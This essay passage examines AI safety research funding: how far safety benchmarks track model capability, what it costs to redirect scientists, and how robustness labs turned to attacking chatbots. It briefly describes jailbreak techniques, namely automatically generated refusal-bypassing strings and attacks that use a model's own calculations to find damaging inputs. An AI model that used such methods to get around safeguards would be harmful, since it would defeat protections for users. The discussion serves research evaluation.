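$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the rank correlation is $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$. A developer could climb that safety ranking mostly by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low, and noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

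About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Robustness tests were split:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
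| GCG | Automatically generated strings that get around refusals | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| PGD | Small pixel changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |

For the two image tests, they used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as the measure of capability.

As models improve, they do better on fixed sets of difficult inputs, but not on tests that search each model for new weaknesses. In 2025, Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to fade with general progress. Results on ImageNet-A and ANLI fit that expectation, but results on jailbreaks don't, at least among the models in the study. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may rank differently.

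In 2023 NSF ruled out gains in ordinary performance, but by this measure a better score on ImageNet-A would be hard to tell apart from such gains. NSF also ruled out work involving an attacker, which includes the robustness tests most distinct from capability. It did leave room for other work that Ren and colleagues found distinct. For example, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had only about a 20% correlation with capability.

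A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a researcher adds a new defense to a fixed model and the score improves, capability can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues considered requiring this kind of comparison but thought such rules were too easy to ignore once a benchmark became popular. They also acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a meaningless test would also be unrelated to capability.

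Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons ordinary research gets taken for safety work: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers present their projects as safety to appeal to grantmakers. The last is the relabeling that critics of NSF's involvement had feared in 2022. It is plausible, but Ren and colleagues studied models and benchmarks, not grant applications, so they couldn't tell how common it is. Their study came out of the Center for AI Safety. The center's director, Hendrycks, had the idea for the study and had already argued that safety research should avoid improving capabilities.

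### What it costs to move a scientist

The best measurement of how funding calls redirect research comes from medicine. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied calls in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked for research on particular subjects. He compared the wording of each call's objectives with scientists' earlier abstracts to see how far each scientist would have to shift their research, then looked at who applied. Earlier abstracts were a sensible choice because nobody can go back and relabel them to suit a call.

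Scientists overwhelmingly applied to calls that matched their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. Money also affected applications, but much less.

Myers estimated in a 2018 working paper that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he called a "qualitatively small difference", takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gave the example of a researcher who switches from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same animals and approach. A comparable step for a computer vision lab might be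 switching from studying stickers on road signs to studying snow on them.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, the published version, still describes the costs of switching as large.

Applying the 2018 figure to AI funding takes several assumptions. Suppose AI researchers are as reluctant to move as medical scientists, the cost rises in proportion to the distance, one lead researcher receives the whole grant, and every dollar of it is extra. Then a year's money divided by $1 million gives the distance a grant could buy:

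| Grant | Money per year | Distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant | $110,000 | 0.11 |
| Largest SLES Foundation grant, over three years | $267,000 | 0.27 |
| Largest SLES Synergy grant, over four years | $375,000 | 0.38 |
| Maryland's GARD award | about $700,000 | 0.7 |
| Largest first-cycle AI Forge project | $1,500,000 | 1.5 |

By this estimate, a SLES grant could shift one researcher's work about a third of the distance between studying one vaccine and studying another. Shifting a researcher's work by a full standard deviation for three years would cost $3 million, so the whole $20 million program would have done this for fewer than seven people.

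If an extra $1 million a year quadruples a scientist's funds, as Myers's fourfold figure implies, the starting amount is about $333,000 a year. NSF's first-round SLES projects got an average of $990,000, or about $330,000 a year if they lasted three years. An academic who could get that much for continuing their own research had no financial reason to change subject for SLES.

The calculation could be far off in either direction. Researchers who work on computers don't have to replace animals or laboratory equipment, so switching topics may be much cheaper for them. But Myers's data are from 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH, and prices have risen since. Many SLES and GARD awards were also shared, and Maryland's team had six professors, which leaves about $117,000 a year for each. The estimate is also for a typical scientist, while a call only needs to find the few who were already thinking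 of switching.

Even researchers who move to a new topic may not stay there. ACSH reported that many of the NIH grantees returned to their earlier interests when the money ran out. It also put the premium for moving at about 65% of an award, which conflicts with a fourfold increase, so the calculation above relies on Myers's abstract.

The calls may still have been worthwhile. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A funder that wants a particular problem solved may do well to select the best people already working near it.

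### Where the calls could have mattered most

Funding was most likely to redirect students. Myers's estimate is about established scientists, and much of the price presumably reflects what they would have to give up. A new doctoral student has no earlier subject to give up and often works on whatever the adviser has money for. At one or two students per typical grant, Open Philanthropy's twelve robustness grants of 2021 probably supported between one and three dozen. If those students would otherwise have worked on, say, faster image compression, the grants added people to the field, even though the professors' subjects look the same before and after. No funder seems to have published a list of the students it paid for or what they did next.

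The calls' vocabulary plausibly influenced research too. Even researchers who only wanted to relabel a project for NSF had to write the rationale and the safety plan, and some may well have come to take the problem seriously after borrowing the funder's words. An abstract like Georgia Tech's, though, is evidence only of the borrowing.

In 2022, supporters of NSF funding hoped it would give AI safety legitimacy, which is harder to measure. A young researcher might come to see safety as a respectable subject because NSF funds it, without ever applying for a grant. Comparing grant winners with other labs would then understate the effect of the funding, because some of the other labs would have been influenced too.

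### The arrival of language models

The largest change of direction in the table above was toward language models, which the robustness calls didn't require. Goldstein, Kolter, Santurkar and Li, who had money from three programs with different definitions of safety, all made this move, as did Chaowei Xiao, another robustness grantee. In GARD, text had been an optional extra. Since researchers with different funders moved the same way at about the same time, the most likely cause is one that affected them all, the sudden success of systems like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

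Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google and didn't depend on academic grants, also went from breaking image classifiers to breaking chatbots, which makes him a rough comparison for academics. Safety articles also increased especially sharply in 2023, according to ETO. SLES can't explain that jump, because its first winners had hardly started by the end of the year.

Supporters of the robustness grants could reply that the money kept a group of people in practice. Kolter's 2023 attacks used the same basic idea as the attacks on image classifiers, which is to use the model's own calculations to find the change to the input that will do the most damage. When chatbots arrived, some labs already knew how to do this. That would be a real, though unplanned, benefit of selecting these labs. Crediting the grants with it would require evidence that funded robustness labs turned to chatbots sooner, or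 did it better, than unfunded ones. Several of these labs had the necessary skills before any of the grants began.
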